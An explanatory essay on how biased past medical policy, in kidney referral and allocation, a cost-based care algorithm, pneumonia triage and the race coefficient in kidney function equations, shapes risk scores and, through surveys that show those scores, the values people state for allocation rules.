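# How bias in past policy enters predictions and then the values people state

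## Value elicitation, predictions and the argument in five steps

Value elicitation means asking people, through surveys or repeated choices, what should count in a decision and how much. People who design rules for allocating organs, housing and other scarce resources use it to decide whom the rules should favour, and some AI developers train models on the answers. Respondents usually read a few facts about each candidate, and sometimes they also see a prediction of how well each candidate will do. That prediction often comes from a risk score, a number fitted to past records that estimates the chance of an outcome such as death or graft failure. Past policies helped produce those records, so the effects of an unfair policy may carry over into the score, then into respondents' answers, and finally into a new rule that looks like what the public asked for.

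Suppose that an online survey asks a respondent to choose which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Patient A has waited five years and has stage 5 kidney disease, which means kidney failure or close to it. Patient B has waited one year and has stage 4 disease, which is severe damage short of failure. Neither has ever donated a kidney. None of these facts favours B. The survey also gives each patient's chance of being alive five years after a transplant, which is 76% for A and 94% for B.

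The two patients are invented, but the four rows contain the same kinds of information that Narayanan, Yu and colleagues (2022) showed people in *How Does Predictive Information Affect Human Ethical Preferences?* The survival chances in that study were between 72% and 98%. In the first experiment, the researchers did not tell participants where the survival figure came from.

### Why designers ask, and how choices become weights

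Any rule for ranking patients contains a view about who should come first. Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009) write in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*, "There are no value-free medical criteria for allocation". Biology largely determines how long a patient will live with a new kidney, but not how much those years should count against years already spent on a waiting list.

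Committees have usually supplied the weights. In a kidney exchange, patients who have a willing but incompatible living donor trade donors, and a computer program searches for the best set of trades. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, complained that committees set the program's priorities in an opaque and ad hoc way, and proposed to estimate them from people's moral judgments instead. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, describe a growing literature with the same aim, much of it based on the principle that designers should consult the people a system will affect. There is also a political reason to consult the public. Persad and colleagues hold that an allocation system is legitimate only if people see it as just, and people have an obvious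 reason to see a rule built on their own priorities that way.

Researchers usually elicit values through pairwise choices, in which a respondent reads two profiles, picks one, and repeats this for many pairs. Freedman and colleagues built eight patient profiles from three attributes. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and was otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. The 289 respondents, recruited online, judged all 28 possible pairs. They chose the healthy 30-year-old light drinker in 94.0% of the comparisons that included that profile, and the 70-year-old heavy drinker with skin cancer in 6.4% of its comparisons.

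To turn choices into numbers, the study used the Bradley–Terry model, which treats each comparison as a contest between two players. Every profile i gets a score p_i, and the model sets the probability that a respondent picks i over j as follows:

P(i over j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j)

The paper gives an example with three patients, a, b and c, and 100 respondents for each pair. Respondents pick a over b 63 times, a over c 72 times and b over c 58 times. With a's score fixed at 1.00, the fitted scores are 0.57 for b and 0.40 for c. Those scores imply about 64, 71 and 59 picks per hundred, close to the counts but not equal, because the model has only two free numbers to match three proportions. Doubling every score would not change the probabilities, because they depend only on the ratios between scores.

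Freedman and colleagues then gave the real scores to the matching program as a tie-breaker. The program first finds the largest possible number of transplants, then chooses among the sets of trades that reach this number by favoring patients with higher scores. In simulations it matched the top profile nearly twice as often as the bottom one. Evenly spaced scores in the same order produced almost the same matches. In a design like this, changes in respondents' answers will affect who gets a kidney mainly by changing the order of the profiles, so a small shift that swaps two nearly equal profiles can matter more than a large shift that leaves the order unchanged. Freedman and colleagues offered the work as a proof of concept and did not recommend using their weights.

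The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which designs US allocation policy, ran its own exercise to help a committee build a points score for ranking kidney candidates. Larkin (2022), in *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys*, reported that 431 people compared eight attributes two at a time, on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely important). A method called the Analytic Hierarchy Process turned the ratings into weights. Participants preferred a candidate with an excellent longevity match to one who had waited 10 to 15 years, but they preferred a previous living donor to the longevity match. Transplant hospital professionals made up 65% of the participants and patients 10%, and Larkin warned that this was "not a public opinion survey". OPTN's *Kidney committee meeting summary* (2025) listed the points score project as paused. *Deceased organ allocation in the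 U.S., moving towards a more continuous system* (2021), a market-design blog post written before the exercise began, expressed concern about using this method to derive priorities from pooled opinions.

This kind of elicitation assumes that people's choices reflect settled values, which is doubtful. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) reports unstable answers when participants saw the same kidney comparisons again in later sessions. Of the 20 people whom Keswani and colleagues interviewed, four changed their opinions during the conversation, and six were unsure of their judgments, noting that more information about the patients might change them. Pooling answers into a single set of scores also assumes that people share roughly the same values, but *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) points out that the answers in the survey by Freedman's group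 varied greatly. These problems don't make the answers worthless, but they do mean that a number on the screen could influence them.

### Verifiable and predictive information

Narayanan and colleagues separate verifiable information, such as a patient's demographics or blood test results, from predictive information, such as the probability that a transplant will succeed. A clerk can look up the date patient A joined the waiting list, and a hospital can confirm whether A ever donated a kidney. But nobody can verify A's predicted 76% chance of surviving five years, even afterward, because it is consistent with A either living or dying. The only check is whether about 76% of the many patients given that prediction survive, a property statisticians call calibration.

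The distinction is not always clear. Doctors stage kidney disease partly from eGFR, an estimate of kidney function that laboratories compute from a blood test, so the disease stage depends partly on a formula too. A survival prediction can also use information from the other rows. If the model used disease stage to compute A's 76%, a respondent who weighs both the stage and the survival chance may count the stage twice. Another respondent may take the percentage as a summary of all the other rows and ignore them.

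People seldom mention predicted outcomes explicitly without being prompted. Freedman and colleagues first asked 100 people to name factors that a kidney policy should consider. Eighty named age, which the instructions had given as an example. Eight named the patient's expected future, meaning life expectancy and quality of life after surgery. That count understates the interest in prognosis, because another 44 mentioned general health, which included factors such as cancer prognosis. Still, a row with a survival percentage may introduce a consideration that few respondents would have raised in that form.

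### Four families of allocation principle

The rows in the example correspond to a well-known classification. Persad and colleagues sorted eight simple principles for allocating scarce treatment into four families.

| Family | Principles | Row in the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Treating people equally | Lottery; first come, first served | Waiting time |
| Favouring the worst-off | Sickest first; youngest first | Disease stage |
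| Maximising total benefit | Most lives saved; best prognosis or most life-years saved | Predicted five-year survival |
| Promoting and rewarding social usefulness | Future usefulness; reciprocity for past service | Past kidney donation |

A prediction of survival after transplant is mainly relevant to the third family. Somebody who thinks that the patient who has waited longest should get the kidney, or that past donors have earned priority, can't learn from it who has waited or donated. Somebody who wants to help the sickest first would instead need a prediction of what will happen to each patient without a kidney.

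Benefit is the difference the transplant makes, so even a respondent who cares only about total benefit needs each patient's chance of survival without a transplant, which the screen doesn't show. Suppose A would have a 30% chance of surviving five years without the kidney and B an 80% chance. The transplant then adds 46 percentage points for A and 14 for B, although the screen shows that B has the higher chance of survival with a transplant.

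Persad and colleagues judged prognosis "undeniably relevant but insufficient alone". For example, it cannot justify giving an extra year to someone who has lived many years when another person will otherwise die having had few. They rejected first come, first served because it favours people with money and connections, and sickest first because it neglects patients who will be just as sick later. They recommended a system that combines prognosis, priority for younger people, lotteries and saving the most lives. In public health emergencies, it also considers people's usefulness.

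### The five premises

The argument that past bias reaches the values people state runs as follows.

1. Past policy treated comparable people differently without good reason, and this changed their recorded outcomes.
2. A score fitted to those records reproduces the difference, even when the score is accurate.
3. Showing people the score changes the values they state.
4. The change is more than the learning of a relevant fact.
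5. Officials or developers then use the answers to justify a policy or to train an AI system.

The conclusion is that the new policy inherits the old pattern, with an appearance of public consent.

In the case of the two patients, doctors might for years have given patients like A poorer follow-up care after a transplant than patients like B, for no medical reason. Fewer patients like A would then have been alive after five years, and a model fitted to their records would put A's chance of surviving that long at 76%. That figure may be right, provided that A will get the same poor care. A respondent who would have chosen A based on waiting time and disease stage would see the prediction in the last row and choose B.

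The fourth premise concerns why that respondent chose B. The reason may be belief change, where the respondent cares about the same things as before but has learned that B will probably live longer. Or it may be weight change, where waiting time has come to matter less to the respondent although no fact about waiting has changed. An analyst who fits scores to the choices sees only that the respondent picked B, so the score for B's profile rises in either case. When patients like A later object to the rule, officials can reply that they asked the public.

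The premises need different kinds of evidence. Hospital records and the history of a policy are relevant to the first two, experiments with respondents to the next two, and the conduct of institutions to the last. Narayanan and colleagues found that predictive information significantly changed how people took the verifiable facts into account, which supports the third premise. Their participants could have reacted the same way to survival chances from a perfectly fair health service, so the finding is not evidence for or against the first two premises.

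### The case for showing predictions

An opposing view is that values people state without knowing the consequences are poor guides to policy. A respondent who ranks waiting time first, unaware that more people will die as a result, has not accepted those deaths. Persad and colleagues call it inappropriate to decide at random between someone who could gain 40 years and someone who could gain four months. To agree or disagree with them about two actual patients, a person needs an estimate of what each could gain.

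Respondents also make their own predictions when the number is hidden. In the study by Freedman and colleagues, respondents chose the 30-year-old light drinker in 94.0% of comparisons when that patient was otherwise healthy and in 76.8% when the patient had skin cancer in remission. The profiles gave no survival figures, so anyone who rated the patient lower for a worse outlook was guessing. In the exercise that Larkin reported, one participant defended a candidate with a very long wait by arguing that passing over such a person probably raises the risk of death, which is also a prediction. Private guesses like these are shaped by the same unequal world as the hospital records, and nobody can inspect them, whereas a published score can at least be tested and corrected.

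Some of the people who build elicitation methods agree that choosers need such information. Freedman and colleagues wrote that whoever finally sets the priorities should have a chance to get expert advice, such as the prognosis for skin cancer in remission. Pivo, Alcorn and colleagues (2025), in *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy*, applied a similar idea to whole policies. Their simulator cut the time to simulate a year of organ allocation from more than six hours to about 15 seconds. They ran 50,000 policy simulations for kidneys and built an interactive website where committee members could analyse the results. A member who favours some set of weights can see their expected effects there.

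Someone who holds this view can grant that past policy was unfair, that the score reproduces the unfairness, and that people answer differently once they see the score. They would deny that the second answer is worse than the first, because the person giving it knows more. On this view, if the 76% reflects bad care, the survey's designers should correct the figure or explain where it came from, and still show it.

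## How past policy enters the outcomes a score learns from

Whether patient A's 76% reflects bad care depends on how the records behind it came about. Historical policy bias is a difference in recorded outcomes caused by past decisions that treated comparable people differently without good reason. A gap between two groups' survival rates is evidence of this bias only if equal treatment would have removed or narrowed the gap and there was no good reason, such as a difference in medical need, for the unequal treatment.

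Past decisions affect records in four ways. Unequal treatment changes what happens to people. Selection determines whose outcomes can be recorded. A convenient measure, such as spending, stands in for what matters. An effective remedy can make a dangerous condition look harmless. Not every case meets the definition of bias, because doctors sometimes have good reasons for treating people differently, but a score fitted to the records can still mislead its users.

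### Unequal treatment changes the outcome

Suppose that 90% of patients with a kidney disease survive five years if their doctors refer them early to a specialist, and 80% if the referral comes late. This holds for everyone. Under the old policy, doctors referred 80% of the people in group A early and 30% of those in group B, for no medical reason. (These invented groups are separate from the two patients in the survey example.) Recorded survival is then:

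Group A: 0.80 × 90% + 0.20 × 80% = 88%

Group B: 0.30 × 90% + 0.70 × 80% = 83%

A model fitted to many of these records, with group membership but not the timing of referral among its inputs, will predict 88% survival for A and 83% for B. Both predictions are calibrated, although the two groups respond identically to treatment. The five-point gap is the 50-point difference in early referral rates multiplied by the 10 points of survival that early referral adds. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that if some patients received worse care in the past, an accurate model will predict worse outcomes for them than for similar patients who received better care.

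Written generally, the score is an average over past treatment:

score(x) = Σ_a P(a | x, old policy) × E[Y | x, a]

Here x is the information the model has about a person, a is a treatment, and Y is the outcome, which is 1 if the person survives and 0 otherwise. The first factor is the share of people with the same x who received treatment a under the old policy. The second is the average outcome among those who received it. Somebody who sees only the 83% can't recover either factor, so they can't tell whether a group responds badly to treatment or seldom got the good treatment.

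A policy-conditional prediction is an estimate of what would happen to a person under a named policy. It replaces the old treatment shares with the shares under that policy:

prediction(x, new policy) = Σ_a P(a | x, new policy) × E[Y_a | x]

Y_a is the outcome a person would have if they received treatment a. If doctors refer everyone early, the prediction is 90% for both groups. If they refer 55% of each group early, it is 85.5% for both. Any policy that refers the two groups at the same rate gives them the same prediction.

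The right figure also depends on which decisions have yet to be made. A patient in group B whose doctor has already referred them late has an 80% chance of survival, and no future referral policy can raise it. The old policy has harmed this patient as well as distorted the records, and a better estimate will not undo the harm. Whether an allocation rule should count the lower chance against the patient is then a moral question. For a patient who has not yet been referred, 83% understates what better care could achieve.

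This bias is different from miscalibration, which a developer could find by comparing predictions with records. In the referral example, that comparison would show nothing wrong. The bias is also different from sampling error, the chance variation that comes from having a limited number of records. With 200 records from group B, the standard error of the 83% is about 2.7 percentage points, so another sample could easily give 80% or 86%. With 20,000 records, it falls to about 0.27 points. Collecting more data under the old policy makes the 83% more precise but doesn't move it closer to 90%.

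### Selective labels

In machine learning, a label is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict. Labels are selective when an earlier decision determines who has one. For example, researchers can observe survival after a kidney transplant only in patients who received one, and they cannot observe how long those patients would have lived without it.

Agarwal, Hodgson and Somaini (2025), in *Choices and Outcomes in Assignment Mechanisms*, studied 175,640 patients who joined the US kidney waiting list between 2000 and 2010. The system offered each kidney to patients in an order that depended mainly on tissue match, location and waiting time. Patients, or surgeons acting for them, could refuse an offer without losing their place. A model of survival after transplant is trained only on the patients who received a deceased donor's kidney, and they were younger than the list as a whole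 (48.8 years old on average at registration, compared with 51.4) and less likely to have diabetes (33.4%, compared with 42.9%).

An analyst can adjust for age and diabetes, but patients also differ in ways that the data don't record. Agarwal and colleagues accounted for these differences by using chance variation in which kidneys patients were offered and changes in the local supply of kidneys, which affect how selective patients can be. They estimated that recipients gained 8.93 years on average, measured as the difference between median survival with and without the transplant. A model that ignored the unrecorded differences gave 8.25 years.

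That seemingly small error matters more when someone uses the model to decide who gets a kidney. For patients who registered in 2005, the actual assignment produced an average gain of 9.29 years, and the best possible assignment would have produced 14.08. When Agarwal and colleagues used the simpler model to choose the assignment, the average gain was 11.75 years, about half of the possible improvement over the actual assignment.

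Records of survival without a transplant have the opposite gap. Yahav and Shmueli (2014), in *Outcomes matter*, call waiting-list data "contaminated" by the allocation policy, because the people who stay on the list differ from those who leave it with a kidney. They found that patients expected to live longer without a transplant were more likely to receive one. The complete records of survival without a transplant therefore come disproportionately from patients with shorter expected survival.

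Some selection happens before any record exists. Anagnostides, Zilberstein and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives*, point out that hospital committees decide who joins the waiting list for a heart, and that regulators effectively cannot see this process. About 20% of US adults on that list between 2010 and 2024 left it for reasons other than a transplant or death. Hospitals had judged more than a third of these people too sick for a transplant.

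The transplant studies are good evidence that selection distorts the records, but they don't show that the selection was unfair, since tissue matching is a good reason to treat two patients differently. Selective labels can also make predictions too favorable for a group that doctors treat badly. If surgeons doubted that patients in group B would do well and operated only on the fittest of them, B's recorded survival could exceed A's, and a score learned from those records would overestimate the typical B patient's chance of survival.

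### A proxy in place of the target

Developers often cannot measure what they want to predict, so they choose a proxy, a recorded quantity that they expect to track it. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The aim was to find the patients with the greatest health needs, and the algorithm used cost as the proxy, predicting how much each patient would cost in the following year.

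The researchers had data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. Patients above the 97th percentile of the score qualified for the programme automatically. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. This raised the Black share of qualifying patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

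The algorithm's cost predictions were close to correct for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year, so predicted cost understated their need relative to that of White patients. This happened even though the algorithm, unlike some formulas for kidney function and donor kidney quality, did not use race as an input. Removing race from a model therefore does not prevent this kind of bias. A similar problem arises when a criminal risk score uses arrest records in place of crimes.

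Obermeyer and colleagues also trained new models on the same data with different labels. In the highest-risk group, 14.1% of patients were Black when the label was total cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. Each model predicted the other's outcome reasonably well, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have had little reason to notice how much the label changed the share of Black patients. Doctors who saw the original scores corrected little of the disparity. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if patients had been picked at random from those with the same scores.

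This case is closer to historical policy bias than the transplant data are, because the lower spending on equally ill people reflects unequal access to care. But no single policy produced the spending gap. The researchers list obstacles such as transport, jobs and child care, along with discrimination and patients' distrust of the health system. Their data show the size of the gap but not how much each cause contributed.

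### A past remedy that hides a risk

In the mid-1990s, researchers in the US tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one system learned a readable rule that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of death. The pattern was real, because hospitals had usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

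In the formula above, the old policy put almost all of the weight for asthma patients on intensive care. Their low predicted risk was correct under that policy. A hospital that used the prediction to send them home would have changed the policy, making the prediction badly wrong for those patients.

Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project. On one dataset they scored 0.86 on a standard measure of ranking accuracy, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. The team decided not to use the networks on patients because, although they could have fixed the asthma problem, they could not tell what similar patterns the networks had learned. Logistic regression had also linked asthma to lower risk, but a researcher could correct that by changing its weight on asthma. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer readable model to data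 on 14,199 of the patients and found the asthma effect again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to be protective, and the researchers suspected the same explanation.

Doctors had a good reason to treat asthma patients aggressively, so this is not historical policy bias as defined here. It still shows how past decisions can make scores misleading. Intensive care made asthma patients look safer than they were, whereas the referral policy made group B look worse than it needed to.

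### What a policy-conditional prediction requires

Estimating E[Y_a | x] from old records requires assumptions that fitting the score does not. One is overlap, meaning that people of every relevant kind received each treatment the new policy might give them. If nearly every pneumonia patient with asthma went to intensive care, hardly any records show what happens when a hospital sends such patients home. A model will still produce an estimate for them, but only by extrapolating from other patients.

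Another assumption is strong ignorability. It requires that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, who received the treatment is unrelated to how they would have fared with or without it. Yahav and Shmueli consider this highly unlikely for transplants, because surgeons and patients accept a kidney when they expect it to do well. They may know things the database doesn't record, such as how frail a patient looks.

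The treatment must also have the same effect under the new policy as under the old one. In the referral example, the 90% survival rate comes from a time when specialists saw about half of all patients early. If doctors refer everyone early, clinics may become crowded and survival may drop to 87%, a possibility the old records can't rule out.

Estimates can change a lot depending on how analysts handle such problems. *Quantifying the Treatment Effect of Kidney Transplantation Relative to Dialysis*, a study of 2,676 Swedish patients on the waiting list, put the survival advantage of a transplant over dialysis at 13.8 years. Recipients have to live long enough to receive a kidney, which makes a transplant look better than it is. When the researchers controlled for this, the advantage fell to between 9.1 and 9.9 years.

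Random variation often helps less than one would hope. Agarwal and colleagues used the chance element in kidney offers to estimate the benefit for patients whose treatment depended on which offers they got. To predict what would happen if kidneys went to a different set of patients, they needed further assumptions, including that some patients are consistently choosier than others, across all kidneys and over time. A policy-conditional prediction is more relevant to somebody choosing a policy than the fitted score is, but it is also less certain, and its errors are harder to find than those of the fitted score, which can be compared with what happened.

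### Predictions that change the outcome

Once people act on a score, it can affect the outcomes that its next version will learn from. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. In their example, a bank charges an applicant a higher interest rate because it considers the applicant likely to default, and the higher rate makes default more likely. A prediction can also make its outcome less likely. Drivers who avoid a road because of a forecast traffic jam may prevent the jam.

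In their notation, θ stands for the model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when people act on that model. Ordinary machine learning treats the distribution as fixed. Here each model produces its own, and developers commonly respond by retraining, which means fitting a new model to the data that the last one helped to create:

θ_{t+1} = the θ that minimises expected error on data from D(θ_t)

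A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the outcomes that follow from acting on its predictions returns the same model. Its predictions are then right about those outcomes, but the outcomes may still be bad.

The referral example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose specialists are short of time, and a hospital decides to refer early only patients with a predicted survival of at least 85%. Everyone in group A, at 88%, now gets early referral, and nobody in group B, at 83%, does. Survival becomes 90% in A and 80% in B. A retrained model predicts these same figures, so the same threshold leads to the same referrals and the model is stable. The gap between the groups has doubled to ten points. With 1,000 patients in each group, deaths fall from 120 to 100 in A and rise from 170 to 200 in B.

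If the hospital instead gives early referral to patients predicted to do worse than 85%, group B is referred early and its survival rises to 90%, while A's falls to 80%. The retrained model then puts A below the threshold, and the groups swap places every time the hospital retrains. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles under certain conditions, including that a small change in the model has only a limited effect on the data. A sharp threshold breaks this condition, because moving a prediction from 84% to 86% changes the referral of a whole group. Even when retraining settles, that doesn't show whether patients were better off before. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij note in *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) that the original framework leaves out the case in which nobody uses a model, so it cannot define the effect of introducing one.

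Van Amsterdam and colleagues studied when a medical model can harm patients and still pass the usual checks. In their hypothetical example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to all patients with end-stage cancer and wants to treat fewer of them because of the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows, and gives the therapy only to patients with good predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients who would have benefited lose the treatment and die sooner, as the model predicted.

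Hospitals often judge such a model by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. In the radiotherapy example, patients with good predictions get the same treatment as before, and the AUC rises only because the others do worse, which widens the gap between the two groups. In the invented referral example, if the groups are the same size, the AUC rises from about 0.55 to 0.60 after the hospital begins to refer only group A early, even though total deaths rise from 290 to 300.

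A rising AUC can also mean that patients are doing better, as it would if the hospital had treated nobody before and then began to treat those with good predicted outcomes. A hospital could also make the opposite mistake and withdraw a model that helps patients. If the patients the model marks as high-risk survive because of its help, its accuracy falls, and the hospital may see only the lower AUC.

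Calibration is more revealing. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that a model that is calibrated before a hospital starts using it stays calibrated afterwards only if its use changed nobody's treatment, or changed it only where treatment makes no difference. A harmful model therefore can't pass both checks in their setting. In the referral example, the original prediction of 83% for group B would no longer match the 80% who survive. But a model that saves lives also loses its calibration, so the check shows that something changed but not whether the change was for the better, and retraining removes the evidence. The researchers also note that calibration is assessed much less often than AUC. Their proofs cover a simple case, with one two-valued patient characteristic and a past policy of treating either everyone or no one, so they do not apply directly to an old policy like the one in the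 referral example. The researchers think the best test is a trial that gives the model to some randomly chosen caregivers and not to others, then compares the two groups' patient outcomes.

Sometimes no later record can show that a prediction was wrong. Mertens, King and colleagues (2021), in *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, discuss patients in a coma whose doctors predict a poor outcome and therefore withdraw life support. These patients die whether the prediction was right or wrong. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* extends the worry to patients who would have died anyway. The prediction doesn't change whether they die, but it changes how their death comes about, so doctors still can't learn from the death whether they were right.

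Better treatments may also go unnoticed. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical rule under which patients with a predicted survival chance below 10% don't receive ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. If the model puts stem-cell transplant recipients below that cutoff, doctors stop using ECMO on them, and the data can't show whether later improvements in the technology would have raised their chances. Public surveys could extend this loop if they showed respondents the resulting survival figures and officials based the next rule on the answers.

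### Can an accurate prediction be biased?

A score can predict cost accurately and still mislead about illness, as the health spending case shows. This partly answers the objection that an accurate prediction can't be biased. But it doesn't answer that objection in the referral example, where the score predicts survival itself. Fewer people in group B survive, and the 83% reflects that correctly.

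The 83% is accurate as the share of people in group B who survive when doctors refer them as they did under the old policy. Someone deciding how doctors should refer patients needs to know what would happen under each alternative, and the fitted score doesn't contain that information. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that social events can always be predicted accurately, however the predictions affect the outcomes, but also shows that such predictions are often undesirable. Accuracy alone is therefore weak evidence that a prediction is a good guide to policy.

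The reply has limits, because a committee that allocates kidneys may have no control over referrals or follow-up care. If that care will stay unequal, 83% is also the correct policy-conditional prediction for the committee's own decision, and showing 90% would mislead people about what a transplant will achieve. The objector may also prefer to reserve the word "bias" for statistical error and say that the old policy was unfair. With either wording, a respondent who takes the 83% as a fact about how well group B can do is still mistaken, even though the number is correct.

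Not every gap in a score comes from past policy. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that diabetes shortens a patient's median survival by 3.58 years with a transplant and by 1.45 years without one, after adjusting for many other characteristics. A perfect tissue match adds more than two years. Allocation rules don't make diabetes dangerous or two people's tissue compatible. The hospitals probably didn't cause all of the asthma pattern either. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, people with asthma probably pay more attention to their breathing and seek help sooner.

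The same gap can have both kinds of cause. Suppose group B also had a medical condition that lowered its survival by three points whether referral came early or late. With the old referral rates, B's recorded survival would be 80%, eight points below A's. Equal referral would remove five of those points and leave three. The predictions would also be 88% and 80% if the medical condition accounted for all eight points, so distinguishing the two situations would require data on who received which treatment and why.

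## The race coefficient in kidney function estimates

For about two decades, US laboratories estimated kidney function with equations that used a multiplier, known as the race coefficient, to raise the result for anyone recorded as Black. A higher result made a patient's kidneys appear healthier, so a Black patient might have to get sicker than other patients before waiting time for a transplant began to count. This is a well-documented reason why some patients lost waiting time.

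This case differs from the referral policy and the spending algorithm because researchers fitted the equations to directly measured kidney function, not to the outcomes of past allocation decisions. The coefficient matters here because it affected whom hospitals listed for transplant and when, which shaped the records to which later survival scores are fitted.

### From a blood test to an estimate

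The glomerular filtration rate (GFR) is the number of millilitres of fluid the kidneys filter from the blood each minute, adjusted for body size. To measure it directly, laboratory staff inject a tracer such as iothalamate and take timed blood and urine samples to see how fast the kidneys remove the tracer. *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* (Mohottige, Olabisi and Boulware, 2023) describes direct measurement as laborious, costly and often impractical.

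Laboratories usually estimate glomerular filtration rate (GFR) from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood when the kidneys filter less. But creatinine also depends on muscle mass, diet and some drugs, such as the antibiotic trimethoprim, which raises it without changing GFR. Equations for estimating GFR use age and sex as rough guides to how much creatinine a person produces.

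For a man whose creatinine is above 0.9 milligrams per decilitre, the equation that the Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration (CKD-EPI) published in 2009 is:

eGFR = 141 × (creatinine / 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.159 if Black

A 59-year-old man with a creatinine of 3.5 mg/dL has an estimated filtration rate of 18.0 mL/min/1.73 m² without the race coefficient. If his record says he is Black, the estimate is 20.9.

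### Where the multiplier came from

The first widely used equation with a race term appeared in 1999. It came from the Modification of Diet in Renal Disease (MDRD) study, a trial of low-protein diets and strict blood pressure control that also measured patients' GFR with iothalamate. The trial had 1,628 participants. According to Brigham and Women's Hospital, 12% of them were Black. Staff assigned each person's ethnicity by skin colour. The researchers used 1,070 of the patients to choose the equation's variables and weights, and tested it on the other 558.

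The equation's developers found that Black patients had higher creatinine than White patients of the same age, sex and measured GFR. A shorter version of the equation, with four variables, multiplied the estimate for Black patients by 1.21. To explain the difference in creatinine, the developers cited earlier studies reporting that Black people have more muscle on average. Mohottige and colleagues object that those studies used convenience samples and poorly validated ways of measuring muscle.

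The muscle explanation could be wrong even if the creatinine difference was real. Diet or something else may have caused the difference, and a variable can improve an equation's predictions even if nobody understands its effect. When researchers tested the MDRD equation on Black patients with high blood pressure, it was more accurate than an older formula based on 249 men. Many specialists saw including Black participants as a step towards equity.

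The 2009 equation drew on ten studies. Its multiplier was 1.159 because measured GFR was on average 15.9% higher in Black participants than in others with the same creatinine, age and sex. Most of the Black participants came from a single trial of people with high blood pressure but not diabetes. Nearly half of its participants had incomes below $15,000 a year. Mohottige and colleagues also report that the equation performed poorly in Ghana and South Africa, and that the coefficient substantially overestimated kidney function in two groups of people of African ancestry living in Europe. This suggests that 15.9% was an average for particular research samples, not a constant that laboratories could apply to every patient recorded as Black.

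### Above and below 20

Adults in the US can begin to accrue waiting time before dialysis once their GFR is 20 or lower. In the example above, a man with an estimate of 18.0 qualifies, but a Black man with the same age and blood test doesn't, because his adjusted estimate is 18.0 × 1.159 = 20.9. His unadjusted estimate would have to fall to 17.3 before the adjusted one reached 20. If he loses two points of kidney function a year, his unadjusted estimate takes about 1.4 years to fall from 20 to 17.3, and he accrues no waiting time during that period unless he starts dialysis.

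The coefficient could also change a patient's recorded stage of disease. Stage 5 begins below 15, so an unadjusted estimate of 14 means stage 5, but multiplying it by 1.159 gives 16.2, which is stage 4. Respondents in the survey example could see the waiting time and disease stage of patients A and B. Both facts could reflect the coefficient even if a hospital clerk confirmed them, so hiding the predicted survival figure would not remove the coefficient's effect.

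The coefficient also affects survival records, though less obviously. Healio's *Black patients coded non-Black in GFR estimation wait-listed earlier for kidney transplant* (2021) describes a study in which Black patients joined the transplant waiting list earlier if their records classed them as non-Black for the estimate, although the time until their kidneys failed was no different. Someone listed earlier in the course of the same disease will have a longer recorded survival from the date of listing, even if they live no longer. Patients listed later may also spend more time on dialysis before a transplant, which could shorten their survival afterwards. A model fitted to these records would attribute both differences to the patients rather than to the coefficient. The studies of the coefficient measured eligibility, listing and transplants, but not how much it changed any survival score.

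### How much time the coefficient cost

*Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient* (Zelnick, Leca and colleagues, 2021) used data from a long-running study of 1,658 Black adults with kidney disease at seven US centres. Participants gave blood every year, so the researchers could calculate each person's eGFR with and without the coefficient and see when each version first fell below 20. The coefficient raised the estimate by an average of 4.8 points among patients whose measured GFR was between 15 and 45. The median time from enrolment to an eGFR below 20 was 1.9 years longer with the coefficient (13.9 years) than without it (12.0 years). Of 1,616 people who started at 20 or above, 462 fell below 20 during the study when the coefficient was used and 589 when it was not.

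The researchers calculated these delays without observing when doctors referred the patients. Someone with an eGFR of 19 may still wait months for an appointment.

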